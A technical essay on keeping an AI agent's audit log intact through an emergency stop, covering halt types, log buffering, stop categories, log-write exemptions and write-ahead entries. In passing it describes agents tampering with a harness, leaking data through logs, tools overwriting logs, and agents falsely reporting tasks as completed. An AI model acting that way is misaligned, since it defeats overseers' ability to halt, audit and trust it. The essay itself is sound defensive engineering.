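# Keeping the audit record intact when an AI system is halted in an emergency

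## What an emergency stop does and how it can silence the log

An emergency stop for an AI system is a control that lets a person or a monitoring program make the system cease acting at once. It matters most for an *agent*, an AI model run in a loop that chooses and takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending email or changing a database. Anyone who investigates afterwards what went wrong depends heavily on the log that the system wrote while it ran. But writing to the log is also an action, so a stop that blocks the system's actions can cut off the log at the same moment.

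A model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the program that turns that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends a request to the model, performs the actions the model's answer calls for, includes the results in the next request, and repeats until the job is done. A *tool call* is one request by the model to do something. The harness usually also writes the *log*, adding each new *entry* without changing earlier ones.

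Suppose a company uses an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. Each of the model's replies contains a batch of tool calls, which the harness runs at ten a second. The harness logs each call as one line of text with the time, the customer's number, the operation and the result. Partway through the job, someone notices that the agent has started deleting records from the old database before their copies have arrived in the new one, and presses stop.

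The people who clean up will want to know which customer the agent touched last, which customers are now in neither database, and what in its instructions or an earlier result triggered its behavior. Some of this information is in the log entries. Other parts are in the text the model was working from, the databases' own files, and any traces the agent left on other systems. The *audit record* is all the entries and preserved data that let an investigator reconstruct the run.

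Deleting a customer's record and appending a line to a log file are both *state changes*, lasting alterations to data or to the world outside the running program. The operating system handles them in much the same way, by writing bytes to a file. If an engineer builds the stop to refuse every write from that moment on, which is the most obvious and thorough design, it blocks log entries along with deletions. The first entries it blocks include those about the stop itself, such as when it took effect and which call it cut off.

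If an emergency stop also stops the log, the file does not show whether the agent kept acting afterward. If the last entry is timed 14:03:07, the agent may have made its last call then, or it may have made forty more through a route that the stop did not cover. An investigator who has only the file cannot tell which happened.

### Where the entries are when the halt arrives

An emergency stop causes a *halt*, meaning that the system can make no further state changes of the kinds the stop covers. Those kinds depend on where the halt is applied, and there are many possible places. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account, or cutting a connection stop it whatever the model produces. Each of these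 measures leaves some of the machinery running, and the effect on the log depends on which parts keep running.

The log entries in the example can be in three places. The newest are in the harness's memory, because writing one line at a time is slow and most programs collect a few lines first. Older ones are in a file on disk. If the company has a log server, copies also wait in a queue to be sent to it over the network. The queue is normally in memory too, but some halts affect it differently from the entries in the harness's memory.

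The agent's *working context* is the instructions, earlier calls and results that the harness sends to the model with each request. It is the best evidence of why the agent did what it did. The harness keeps this context in memory, and many harnesses also save a running copy to disk.

Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, sends its logs out every 5 seconds by default, according to documentation from its maker, Anthropic. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, part of an open standard for how programs record and ship data about their own running, gives the same figure. If a harness logs ten entries a second and flushes them (moves them from memory to their destination) every five seconds, it can have 50 entries in memory just before a flush. Killing the process at that moment loses all 50, and killing it at a random moment loses 25 on average. Shortening the interval to one second, as in a configuration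 example that Anthropic gives for short tasks, reduces the maximum loss to 10.

The figure of 50 lost entries applies when the log server is healthy. By default, OpenTelemetry lets a single delivery run for 30 seconds before the program gives up on it. If the server has stalled and the program is killed at the end of that wait, the log loses the 50 entries in the stuck delivery and the 300 waiting behind them.

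How much 50 missing entries matter depends on how fast the stop was. If a person presses the button a minute after the first bad deletion, the entry for that deletion has already been written out from memory, and the missing entries cover only the final seconds. The clean-up still needs them, because they show which customers are most likely to be half-moved. But an automatic stop that fires within a second of the first bad deletion erases the entry for that deletion. A faster stop limits harm better, but the *tail* it loses (the last entries before the halt) is more likely to include the first bad deletion.

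Emergency stops are becoming faster. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI now has an AI monitor read its agents' reasoning and alert staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The agent in the example could make 18,000 tool calls in that time, and nearly all of their log entries would survive the stop. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases, which would put the offending call in the last few seconds of the log.

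### Seven halts and their effects

The table gives the usual outcome of each halt when the harness keeps a log file on its own machine and also sends entries to a server.

| Halt | Entries in memory | Entries on disk | Entries waiting to be sent | Working context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the process | Gone | Survive | Gone | Gone, except for any saved copy |
| Cutting power | Gone | The most recent may vanish | Gone | Gone, except for any saved copy |
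| Pausing | Intact but frozen | Survive | Intact but unsent | Intact but frozen |
| Revoking credentials | Intact | Survive, and the file grows | Rejected, if delivery needs the same credentials | Intact, and growing |
| Making storage read-only | Cannot reach the disk | Survive, but the file stops growing | Still go out | Intact, but the saved copy stops |
| Isolating the network | Intact | Survive, and the file grows | Stuck, then discarded | Intact, but idle if the model runs elsewhere |
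| Restoring a snapshot | Gone | Those since the snapshot vanish | Gone | Reverts or disappears |

To kill a process, an operating system can ask it to close, which gives it a chance to empty its buffers, or end it by force, which does not. The table assumes the process is ended by force. As Joshi notes, entries the harness has already handed to the operating system survive either way, because the operating system holds them and is still running.

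Killing a harness may not stop the work it started, because a command launched by the agent often runs as a separate process. Joshi saw other harnesses crash and leave such a command to finish on its own. In Crewroom, the harness Joshi built, killing the harness also ended the command in all three runs. An ordinary stop did worse. Pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running until it finished, also in all three runs. These are only a few runs on one program, but they show that a halt can leave a false entry as well as a missing one.

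Cutting power also stops the operating system, and any data it had accepted but not yet put on the disk is lost. According to Linux man-pages' *write(2)*, the reference page for the system's basic write operation, a successful write does not guarantee that the data has reached the disk, and the only way to be sure is to call a second operation, fsync, that forces it there. An entry that survives a loss of power is *durable*, but making entries durable slows logging. An entry that isn't durable can be lost even if the harness reported it as written several seconds before the power went out. The last line in the file may also be cut off partway through.

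If an administrator pauses the process, every entry and the whole working context stay in memory unchanged, but nothing leaves memory either. The 50 entries stay there until someone resumes the process, which also lets the agent continue its work unless someone has first revoked its access to the databases. If the operator instead kills the paused process the next morning to reclaim the machine, the entries are lost, just as they would have been in an immediate kill. OpenTelemetry addresses a routine version of this problem. Some cloud platforms run a program only for the length of one request and may then suspend it before it has sent its data, so OpenTelemetry lets the program force an early flush.

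Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords and digital keys that give the agent access to the databases. The harness keeps running, so when the agent requests another deletion and the database rejects it, the harness logs the rejection. This halt can therefore produce a richer log than any other, because it records everything the agent attempted after losing access. That is true only if the log doesn't depend on the same keys. If one account gives access to both the databases and the log server, revoking it cuts off both, and logging can fail with little or no warning. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default keeps running normally when the log server is unreachable or rejects its data, and it drops the entries without showing an error.

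Read-only storage is the clearest case of the conflict described at the start of this section. An administrator switches the volume that holds the new database to read-only, and the log file is on the same volume. Nobody can alter existing log entries while the setting holds, but the harness cannot add new ones. Under Joshi's rule, a harness should log any call with side effects before the tool starts. A harness that follows this rule strictly will refuse to make calls it cannot log, so the agent stops altogether. A harness that ignores log errors will go on deleting customers from the old database, which is on another volume, without recording the deletions locally. In either case, the queue to the log server still works, because sending data over a network does not need a writable disk.

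Network isolation reverses this. The local file keeps growing, but the server receives nothing. If the model runs in a provider's data centre, as most do, the agent also stops getting replies and soon goes idle. If the model and the databases are inside the isolated zone, the agent keeps working, but on the company's log server it appears to have stopped at the moment of the halt. Under OpenTelemetry's defaults, a program stops trying to deliver a batch after 30 seconds and must then discard it. By then about 300 new entries have gathered, and they form the next batch to be discarded. The queue holds 2,048 entries and never comes close to filling, so an alert for a full queue will not trigger. After ten minutes, about 6,000 entries exist only in the local file, on a machine that the responders may be about to wipe.

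Restoring an earlier snapshot does the most harm to the log, but it is tempting because it also repairs the most damage. A snapshot is a copy of a machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, at one moment. Restoring it reverses the bad deletions but also erases every local log entry that described them. With hourly snapshots, this can erase 36,000 entries, and only those already copied to another machine survive.

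Restoring a snapshot that includes memory also restores the agent's working context from before the faulty step, so the agent may well repeat that step. The system also resends any log entries that were queued when the snapshot was taken. Restoring only the databases avoids both problems and leaves the log file intact, but the log then contains entries for changes that are no longer in the data.

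### Stop categories for machinery

Factory engineers had to decide how abruptly to stop a machine long before software engineers did. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page for users of the company's robot arms, summarizes them. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

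Emergency stops have a separate standard, ISO 13850, which allows only categories 0 and 1, with a risk assessment to decide between them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) states this rule, and iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the current edition, lists the same two categories. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 in dangerous situations and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

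A forced kill or a power cut resembles a category 0 stop. An orderly shutdown corresponds to category 1. The harness accepts no new tool calls, lets the running one finish, empties its buffers, and only then exits and gives up its credentials. OpenTelemetry requires an orderly shutdown to include a flush, so the 50 entries reach the log server if it responds in time. A pause in which the harness stays up with its database connections open corresponds to category 2. Restoring a snapshot matches none of the three categories because it is a reversal rather than a stop, and ISO 13850 expressly excludes reversal from its scope.

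Killing the process matches category 0 only loosely. ISO defines category 0 as removing power from the machine's actuators, the motors and cylinders that make it move, and does not require cutting power to the controller. An agent's actuators are its tools, and the harness is closer to a controller. On that reading, the software equivalent of category 0 is to cut off tool access abruptly, for instance by revoking the database credentials, while the harness keeps running and logging. Killing the process does more than category 0 requires, and the log is lost as a result.

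ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) supports this narrower reading. It says an emergency stop must override every other function of the machine without impairing other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people and fire suppression. Some auxiliary equipment may also have to keep running, such as brakes or the magnetic chuck holding a workpiece. Resetting the stop must not start the machine, a rule that many software halts break. An agent that has been retrying a refused deletion will succeed as soon as someone restores its credentials, and a process that an administrator unfreezes resumes mid-step.

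A hard stop can also do harm directly. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot cell that avoids category 0 stops because a walking robot falls over when it loses power. The system instead halts the robot standing and keeps it balanced, which the paper tentatively compares to category 1. Killing an agent can similarly do harm by leaving an operation half finished, such as when it has deleted a customer but not yet saved the copy.

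The argument against making every software stop a category 1 stop is that it takes time and depends on the harness working correctly. The running call continues during the grace period, and an agent that has tampered with the harness can use that time to keep acting. *ARC-2* (2026), a governance scheme for AI systems that applies the three categories to machines such as patient-handling robots, divides the cases by severity. When a handover of control fails to complete in time, the system makes a category 1 or 2 stop, depending on the task and the surroundings. A breach of a hard safety limit may call for a category 0 stop whatever the task. *ARC-2* also treats withdrawing a system's authority and physically stopping it as separate acts. This distinction applies well to agents, because an agent without credentials has lost its authority but is still running.

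### Stopping at the model

All seven halts act on the harness or what surrounds it. Someone can also stop the run at the model, which then produces no further output. This can prevent evidence from being captured even though the harness, disk and network all keep working. The security researcher Olejnik describes this problem in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*. In many pipelines, the model's output determines which tool runs next, so ending the run at the model means no more tools are called, including any that capture evidence. A pipeline that was supposed to act as an auditor or evaluator also stops doing so.

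Suppose the migration has a second tool that copies each customer's record before and after the move, and the agent is instructed to call it after every batch. The harness's log would show the deletions, but the before-and-after copies, which an investigator needs to repair a damaged record, exist only if the model calls the tool. If the emergency stop comes after a batch of deletions but before that call, the copies for that batch are never made, so there is nothing in a buffer to flush.

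The log may not even show that anything unusual happened. Joshi lists several ways a harness can record an abnormal ending as a normal one. An error that part of the program handles locally is stored as "completed", and Crewroom recorded a reply as complete when it had broken off without a stated reason. Joshi's remedy is to end every run with exactly one recorded reason, because otherwise a run that died looks the same as one that finished.

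### Work that outlives the agent

The record is also useful during the halt, before any investigation. By the time someone presses stop, the migration agent may have scheduled a nightly job to delete leftover customers from the old database and asked a second agent to correct addresses in the new one. Halting the first agent stops neither the job nor the second agent. Perez points out that a halted system leaves behind tasks and instructions it has already scheduled or sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

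Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a procedure for this called *coordinated shutdown*. Lu designed it for testing AI systems, but it carries over to the migration with little change. While agents run, the environment records the work each one starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions that work uses. To stop the agents, a shutdown controller goes through the record, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.

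The order of the shutdown steps can matter. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent first would start the task, so the controller has to disable the task beforehand. Once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information out, shutdown cannot necessarily undo it.

Lu requires that the agents be unable to modify these records, because an agent that could erase the entry for a scheduled job could keep that job from being cancelled. An emergency halt can also erase the entry. If the migration agent schedules its nightly job three seconds before a forced kill, and the harness writes log entries to disk only every five seconds, the only entry that mentions the job may still be in memory and be lost. The controller then finds nothing to cancel, and that night the job deletes customers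 from the old database even though no agent is running.

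## Whether log writes should be exempt from the halt

Engineers can build a stop that blocks an agent's changes but lets log entries through. The argument for this exemption is that investigators need entries about the agent's last actions and the halt itself, and an entry that nothing acts on doesn't have the kind of effect a halt exists to prevent.

As Perez notes, changes completed before a halt remain after it. In the customer migration, pressing stop prevents more deletions but doesn't restore the customers already deleted. Blocking the log entry for the last deletion achieves nothing, because that customer is already gone.

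Investigators need to know the order of events around the halt as well as the events themselves. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, describes two runs with identical records. The harm came before the stopping point in one run and after it in the other, so a stop could have prevented only the later harm. Nobody can tell the runs apart without the timing, and collecting more runs that lack it doesn't help. *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (2026), a design for business software, exempts log writes from the halt. Each of its three hard stops writes an entry as it halts the work, because in a regulated company the absence of a decision can matter as much as a decision.

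The argument for exempting log writes is weakest in its claim that an entry has no effect. Many programs read logs and act on them, so an entry can have an effect unless no program reads the file.

### Entries that something acts on

In *event-sourced* software, the log is the data. *Event Sourcing* (2005), an early account of the pattern, describes a program that stores every change as an event, in order, and can rebuild its current state by replaying the events from the start. If the new customer database worked this way, appending the event "customer 4812 deleted" would itself delete the customer. If all log writes were exempt from the halt, the agent could keep deleting customers.

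The exemption should cover certain kinds of entry rather than a whole file. In the system described in *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), an agent can submit only intentions, and a separate program checks them and writes the log. After a halt, such a program could record that the agent asked to delete customer 4812 and was refused, using a kind of entry that is ignored when the system's state is rebuilt from the log. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit for coding agents whose log similarly separates events meant for the model from internal bookkeeping, which includes a user's pause. If the software can't distinguish a description of a change from the change itself, the audit entries need a separate log.

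Writing a log entry can also start new work. In ActiveGraph, the agent software that Nakajima (2026) presents in *The Log is the Agent*, pieces of code run when particular events appear. They may call a model or a tool, and they append new events that trigger more code. A demonstration that researched three companies made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls this way, with no central script. Ordinary business software can behave similarly, since the event store delivers each saved event to every service subscribed to it, according to *Pattern*, a reference page on event sourcing.

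Suppose the company runs a job that watches the migration log and deletes the old record of any customer marked "copied". The harness copies a customer's record, someone presses stop, and a second later the harness writes the buffered entry to the log. The entry is true, but it triggers another deletion after the halt. Because the job is at fault, the halt should stop it and let the harness write the entry. Alternatively, audit entries can go to a store that no such job reads. Programs that only alert a person can keep reading the entries.

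If an agent reads its log as memory, an entry written during a halt does nothing while the agent is stopped but may steer it after a restart. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a log that several coding agents share so that one can continue another's work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes harnesses in which a failed tool call prompts a new memory and repeated failures mark one of the agent's skills for revision. Joshi notes that a harness may report to the model that a person denied a request when the stop had withdrawn it. On weaker evidence, Joshi also warns that a marker left by a crash can survive a deliberate stop, so that a restart resumes the work someone had stopped.

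OpenHands keeps its internal events out of the model's view, and a harness can do the same with audit entries. The agent still needs to know that a halt took place, so the harness can give it a separate notice that is short and accurate.

### Leaks and floods

A compromised component can use an exempt log to send data out. If each entry has a free-text field of 200 characters and the harness sends ten entries a second, an attacker can move 7.2 megabytes of customer data an hour. Fixed fields reduce this. If the attacker can choose only a customer number from a million possibilities, each entry carries about 20 bits, and the total falls to 90 kilobytes an hour. A limit of one entry a second cuts that to 9 kilobytes, still enough to send a password. When the emergency is a suspected data theft, entries should go only to a place that outsiders cannot read.

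Logs can also hold secrets even when no one has attacked the system. Vault, a widely used program that stores passwords and keys for other software, replaces most text in its audit log with keyed hashes by default. These are fingerprints that only the holder of a secret key can compute. They let investigators check whether a known value appears in the log without the log revealing it. According to *Audit logging*, by Vault's maker HashiCorp, Vault can no longer compute fingerprints for a log's old entries after someone disables that log. A halt that disables the log would therefore make even the surviving entries less useful.

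An attacker may want to destroy log entries. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. It recommends storage that only the agent's runtime can write to and that is either append-only or tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. If the exemption covers ordinary file writes, a malicious tool can still overwrite the log during the halt.

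A log can also fill the disk. If the halted agent retries a refused deletion ten times a second and each entry takes 500 bytes, the log grows by 432 megabytes a day, enough to fill the 390-megabyte log partition described in HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices*. A database on the same disk may then fail too. Low disk space can also trigger a script. According to man.cx's copy of the *auditd.conf* manual page, the Linux audit daemon, which records security events, can run a script when space gets low. Even an entry that no program reads can therefore set off a job by using up space.

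A rate limit and a separate partition can handle a flood of log entries. But a limiter that silently discards entries creates the gap in the record that the exemption was meant to prevent. It is better for the limiter to write one entry giving the number of similar entries it left out.

### Conditions for exemption

These cases suggest that log writes can safely continue through a halt if they meet five conditions:

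- The log is append-only: the writer can add entries but cannot change or remove earlier ones.
- No program acts on the entries except to alert people, and the agent does not read them after a restart.
- Every entry has a fixed format, with a set list of short fields and no free text from the agent.
- The log has a rate limit and its own storage.
- The log writer has a separate identity: an account that the agent cannot use and that can do nothing except append entries.

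The exempt path accepts only fixed-format entries, so it cannot carry the agent's working context, which is almost all free text. Responders have to preserve that context where it is.

### When to stop everything at once

The opposing view is that an emergency stop should halt everything, even if the last log entries are lost. An exemption relies on software to tell log writes from other writes during an emergency, and that software may have bugs or be under attack. A total stop doesn't require this distinction. Joshi makes a related point about tools that are still running when someone presses stop, describing killing a tool's whole process group as "clean", though it leaves partial work. The loss of log entries is also limited. The migration agent would normally lose at most 50.

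A total stop, including log writes, is right when physical harm is imminent and nobody can stop the machine without stopping its log. A robot arm moving at one metre a second travels 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so even a brief wait for the log could injure someone. If an engineer can cut power to the motors and leave the controller running, stopping the arm doesn't conflict with keeping the log. A total stop is also right when an attacker controls the harness, because its later log entries may be false and keeping it running gives the attacker more time. The same applies if data is leaking through the log and nobody can close that route separately.

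A company can lose less of the audit record in a total stop by recording each action before it happens. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and answers only after its database has saved the decision to disk. Shaw killed the service 15 times while requests were arriving, and every decision that a client had received was in the record, though Shaw did not test a power cut. With such a record, a total stop loses the results of the last calls and the entry about the halt, but the approvals of those calls are kept.

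### Stopping when the log fails

The converse rule is that a system should stop when it can no longer log. Otherwise an attacker could break the log first and then act unseen. SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, covers logging failures in control AU-5. The control, as reproduced in csf.tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to alert chosen staff within a chosen time and then take further actions it has defined in advance. A stricter addition, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, requires a full shutdown, partial shutdown or reduced mode of operation unless another way of logging is available.

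When the disk is full, the Linux audit daemon can ignore the problem, send a warning, delete the oldest logs, run a script, stop recording, restrict the machine to a single administrator, or shut it down. OpenStack's *V-38468*, an older security guide, lists "stop recording" as the default, which leaves the machine running unaudited. For systems that must meet a particular security certification, Red Hat's *Configuring the audit Service* instead requires a shutdown or single-administrator mode.

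The rule makes every logging fault a fault in the whole system. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists requirements for application servers to shut down when logging fails "unless availability is an overriding concern". Vault refuses any request that it cannot log in at least one place, so even a small fault is enough to block requests, such as a full disk, a crashed log collector, or a single entry that is too long because it lists many certificates. In *Audit device throwing errors*, a discussion on HashiCorp's user forum, one user reports that the system log's rate limit can have the same effect. A rate limit meant to protect the log can therefore stop the system if the program treats a refused entry as a failure.

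In Shaw's tests, the service refused about a quarter of all requests when the database crashed for 20 seconds of a 75-second run. Recording also slowed normal work. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could typically get 58.5 decisions a second before delays became long, which is enough for five agents working at the speed of the migration agent, but not six. Distance from the database mattered more than disk speed, because the service locks the customer's log for each entry and exchanges several messages with the database before releasing it. With 50 milliseconds of delay added in each direction, the service delivered about one decision a second.

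A company can apply the rule to only some calls. Shaw's client software has a strict setting, which refuses a call when no decision arrives, and a lenient one, which lets the call run and saves a marker that it ran without a decision. Across crashes of three components, no call under the strict setting ran without a recorded approval. Under the lenient setting, every call ran and left either a decision or a marker. The migration could use the strict setting for deletions and the lenient one for address lookups.

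### Keeping the two rules from triggering each other

The two rules can interfere with each other in both directions. Suppose responders halt the migration by making a disk read-only, and the Linux audit daemon writes to that disk. Its next entry will fail. If an administrator has set the daemon to shut the machine down on a disk error, the shutdown will erase the working context in the harness's memory. Without the shutdown, most of the evidence would have survived the halt.

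A failed log can also halt the system, and the halt can then prevent the repair. HashiCorp warns that when Vault's only log is blocked, an administrator cannot add a second log or move the first, because Vault would have to log those requests too. *Recover from a blocked audit scenario while using local syslog socket* reports that Vault also rejects the command to disable the log. As an emergency measure, if the security team approves, the article suggests starting a dummy program that accepts the entries. Vault then resumes work, but the suggested command does not save the entries to disk, so Vault meets its logging requirement without keeping a record.

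A restart can run into the same deadlock. Vault's emergency stop is called sealing, and a sealed Vault accepts little except requests to check its status or unseal it. In *Vault failing to unseal after server reboot*, a user describes a Vault that would not unseal because it could not write to its log file. The user could not disable the log either, because Vault was still sealed.

An emergency stop should first remove the agent's ability to act, without waiting for the log. The log writer should then record the halt, have a fixed time to save the remaining entries, and close last. While the halt is in force, a log failure should only raise an alert.

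The stop command has to work without a log entry, or a broken log would disable it. HashiCorp's *Audit logging* lists sealing among the few commands that Vault does not audit. But HashiCorp's support article *Sealing Vault* includes an example from 2018 that shows an audit entry for the command. In that example, sealing took about 1.2 seconds, and Vault noted its completion in a separate operational log.

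When the log itself is failing, the system should halt while it can still write entries. Red Hat's settings reserve some disk space for this purpose. Once free space falls to the reserve, the machine switches to single-administrator mode and logs the administrator's repairs in the reserved space. A 50-megabyte reserve would hold 100,000 entries of 500 bytes each. For an agent, the equivalent is to block new tool calls at that point but keep the harness, the log writer and the repair tools running.

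A second log destination makes this stop less likely, and HashiCorp recommends at least two. They help only if they don't fail together. For example, two files on the same disk both stop growing when someone makes the disk read-only.

Restarting reverses the order. The administrator restores the log, writes a test entry, confirms that it arrived, and only then gives the agent its access back.

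## Actions in progress when the halt arrives

The harness in the customer migration writes one log line per call, and it can do so only after the call finishes because the line includes the result. If each call takes 0.3 seconds and the harness starts ten a second, about three calls are in progress at any moment. A forced kill leaves no line for those three, however often the harness flushes its log, and any of them may have changed a database.

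Database designers faced this problem decades ago. When a database loses power halfway through a change, the disk holds the only evidence of what was in progress. Designers solved this with *write-ahead logging*, in which the database saves a log entry describing each change before making it.

### Write-ahead logging in databases

*ARIES*, a 1992 paper from IBM by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, describes the method in detail. The database first puts a numbered log record in a memory buffer, with enough information to repeat the change and to reverse it. It then writes the log, up to and including that record, to storage that survives a crash. It may overwrite the old data on disk only after that. Similarly, a transaction, which is a group of changes that must all happen or all not happen, does not count as complete until all its log records are in crash-safe storage.

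After a crash, the database reads the log, repeats any logged changes that are missing from the disk, and then reverses the changes of unfinished transactions. Each page of data stores the number of the last log record applied to it, so the database can tell that a change is missing if the page's number is lower than the number of the change's log record.

### Three entries for each tool call

Several recent systems also log before acting. In *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), developed at Meta, the model's proposed action enters the log as an intention. Other programs vote on it, and a separate program carries it out and logs the result. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that stores its records before anything they authorize leaves the process. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), a design for cloud functions, logs each outgoing call before forwarding it and completes the record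 when the response arrives. A crash can then leave a record of an action that never happened, but "never an effect without a record".

An investigator of a halted agent needs three entries for each call:

- The *intent* entry gives the tool, the arguments and a unique identifier for the request. The harness makes it durable when it accepts the request from the model.
- The *dispatch* entry marks that the harness is about to send the request. The harness makes it durable just before sending.
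- The *outcome* entry holds whatever came back, including an error or silence until the deadline.

Separate intent and dispatch entries are useful because calls often wait before the harness sends them. Calls may queue because one model reply contains 20 deletions, or a call may wait ten minutes for a person's approval. If the harness saved only the intent, an investigator would have to treat every waiting call as possibly sent.

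| Entries that survive | What an investigator may infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent only | The model asked for the action, but the harness did not send it | Why it was not sent |
| Intent and dispatch | The harness had sent the request or was about to | Whether the service received it, acted on it, or may still act on it |
| Intent, dispatch and outcome | The harness received a reply or stopped waiting | Nothing about whether the service acted, if the reply is a clear success or refusal. After a timeout or server error, the same as in the row above |

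The first row holds only if the harness forces the dispatch entry to disk before sending and nobody has cut off the end of the log. The last row is weaker than it looks because a server can make a change and then fail while reporting it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an HTTP error alone does not prove that nothing happened.

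Even a clear success in the log does not establish that the task produced the intended result. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failures, distinguishes between sending a request, the lasting change it makes on the service, and the result the task called for. A dispatch entry is evidence about whether the request was sent, and an outcome entry is evidence about the change on the service. Someone has to look at the customer's record to determine whether it arrived in usable form.

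A stop can arrive between two log entries. Joshi observes that a harness can start a tool after a stop has arrived if it checks only once per step, and that checking before every tool start prevents this. With write-ahead entries, the check should come after the dispatch entry is saved to disk and immediately before the request is sent, because a stop may arrive during the disk write. If the harness finds a stop then, it records the outcome as "not sent".

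*Agentao* (2026), another agent runtime, writes a closing event for cancelled calls too, so every started call has a recorded outcome. This makes a log easier to read, but "cancelled" must not be used to mean "did not happen". If the request had already been sent, the accurate outcome is "stopped waiting, effect unknown".

### Why some outcomes stay unknown

The two generals problem is a standard illustration of this difficulty. Two generals on opposite hills must attack at the same hour, but they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a time but cannot rely on it until a confirmation arrives. The second cannot know whether the confirmation arrived without another message. Further messages never remove the doubt, because whoever sends the last one doesn't learn whether it arrived. A harness that has sent a deletion request and received no reply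 is in a similar position, because it cannot distinguish a lost request from a lost reply.

Checking the service afterwards helps, but the check can miss a request that is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) injected faults into six simulated services and checked agents' actions against a ledger of what the services had done, over 25,930 runs. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked the service before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. In many of these, they had checked, found nothing, and sent a second request before the first one arrived.

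Li also proves that no amount of checking can fix this unless there is a limit on how long a request can be delayed. An agent that always finishes the job when its first request is lost must at some point send a second. If the first request was only slow and takes effect after that point, the agent has seen exactly the same things up to then, so it still sends the second request and the action happens twice.

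An investigator can make the same mistake by searching the database a few seconds after the halt, finding customer 4812 still there, and recording that the deletion failed. Unlike the agent, investigators don't need to send anything again, so they can wait. If the service guarantees that it finishes or drops every request within two minutes, and its search results lag by another two, a search after four minutes will show whether the deletion went through. Few services document such a limit. In one of Li's experiments, with delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait was long enough in 82% of cases. Li chose those delays for the model, so the percentage is weak evidence about real services.

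Cancelling the request doesn't reliably settle its outcome either. According to *Airlock* (2026), a tool that receives a cancellation under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, "is not obligated to actually stop the work". *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that tools running in their own threads could carry on after the agent framework had cancelled them.

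The agent's own summary is also poor evidence. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

### Request identifiers

A database recovering from a crash can check the number on each page to see whether a change was saved. An outside service can offer a similar check if the harness sends a unique identifier with each request and the service stores it with the change. Programmers call this identifier an *idempotency key* because it is usually used to make repeated requests harmless. A service that receives the same key twice acts only once. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2022) proposed a standard place for the key in web requests, but the draft has since expired without becoming a standard.

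A program that loses a reply normally resends the request with the same idempotency key. Responders should not do this after an emergency stop, because if the first request never arrived, the second will carry out the action that someone just halted. They should instead look up the key with a read-only query.

Xu (2026) measured the lookup's effect in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. Xu's runtime reserves a record for each action, marks it as in flight before sending the action, and marks it complete afterwards. Xu crashed the runtime after the service had acted but before the runtime had recorded completion. All 100 such cases stayed ambiguous without the lookup, even though the keys had prevented any duplicates, and none stayed ambiguous with it. Xu wrote both the runtime and the service, so the result shows what is possible when a service keeps good records, but not how many services do.

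Many services don't keep such records. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* points out that a harness can save an identifier in its own log, but that this cannot create the missing record at the receiving end. In Li's simulated services, which follow common industry practice, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed a key accepted one. When Li added key support to all eleven, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the second.

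The identifier therefore belongs in the intent entry, which is on disk before the request is sent. *ACRFence* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. An agent sends $500 to a payee, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint that predates the payment. It then makes the payment again under a new identifier, so the bank treats it as a new request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes the identifier from the agent, the action, its content and a rounded time, so that a retry can produce the same one. A retry in the next time period would still get a different identifier, so saving the identifier is safer than recomputing it.

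For its own databases, the company can add a table of request identifiers without outside support and have each deletion write its identifier there in the same transaction. Since a transaction happens entirely or not at all, the identifier is in the table if and only if the deletion took effect.

### What makes an entry durable

All of this relies on entries being on disk when the harness treats them as saved. An entry passes from the harness's buffer through the operating system's cache to the drive, which may have its own cache. A power cut can erase the drive's cache too, so fsync, the forced flush, also sends the drive a command to write its cached data to permanent storage.

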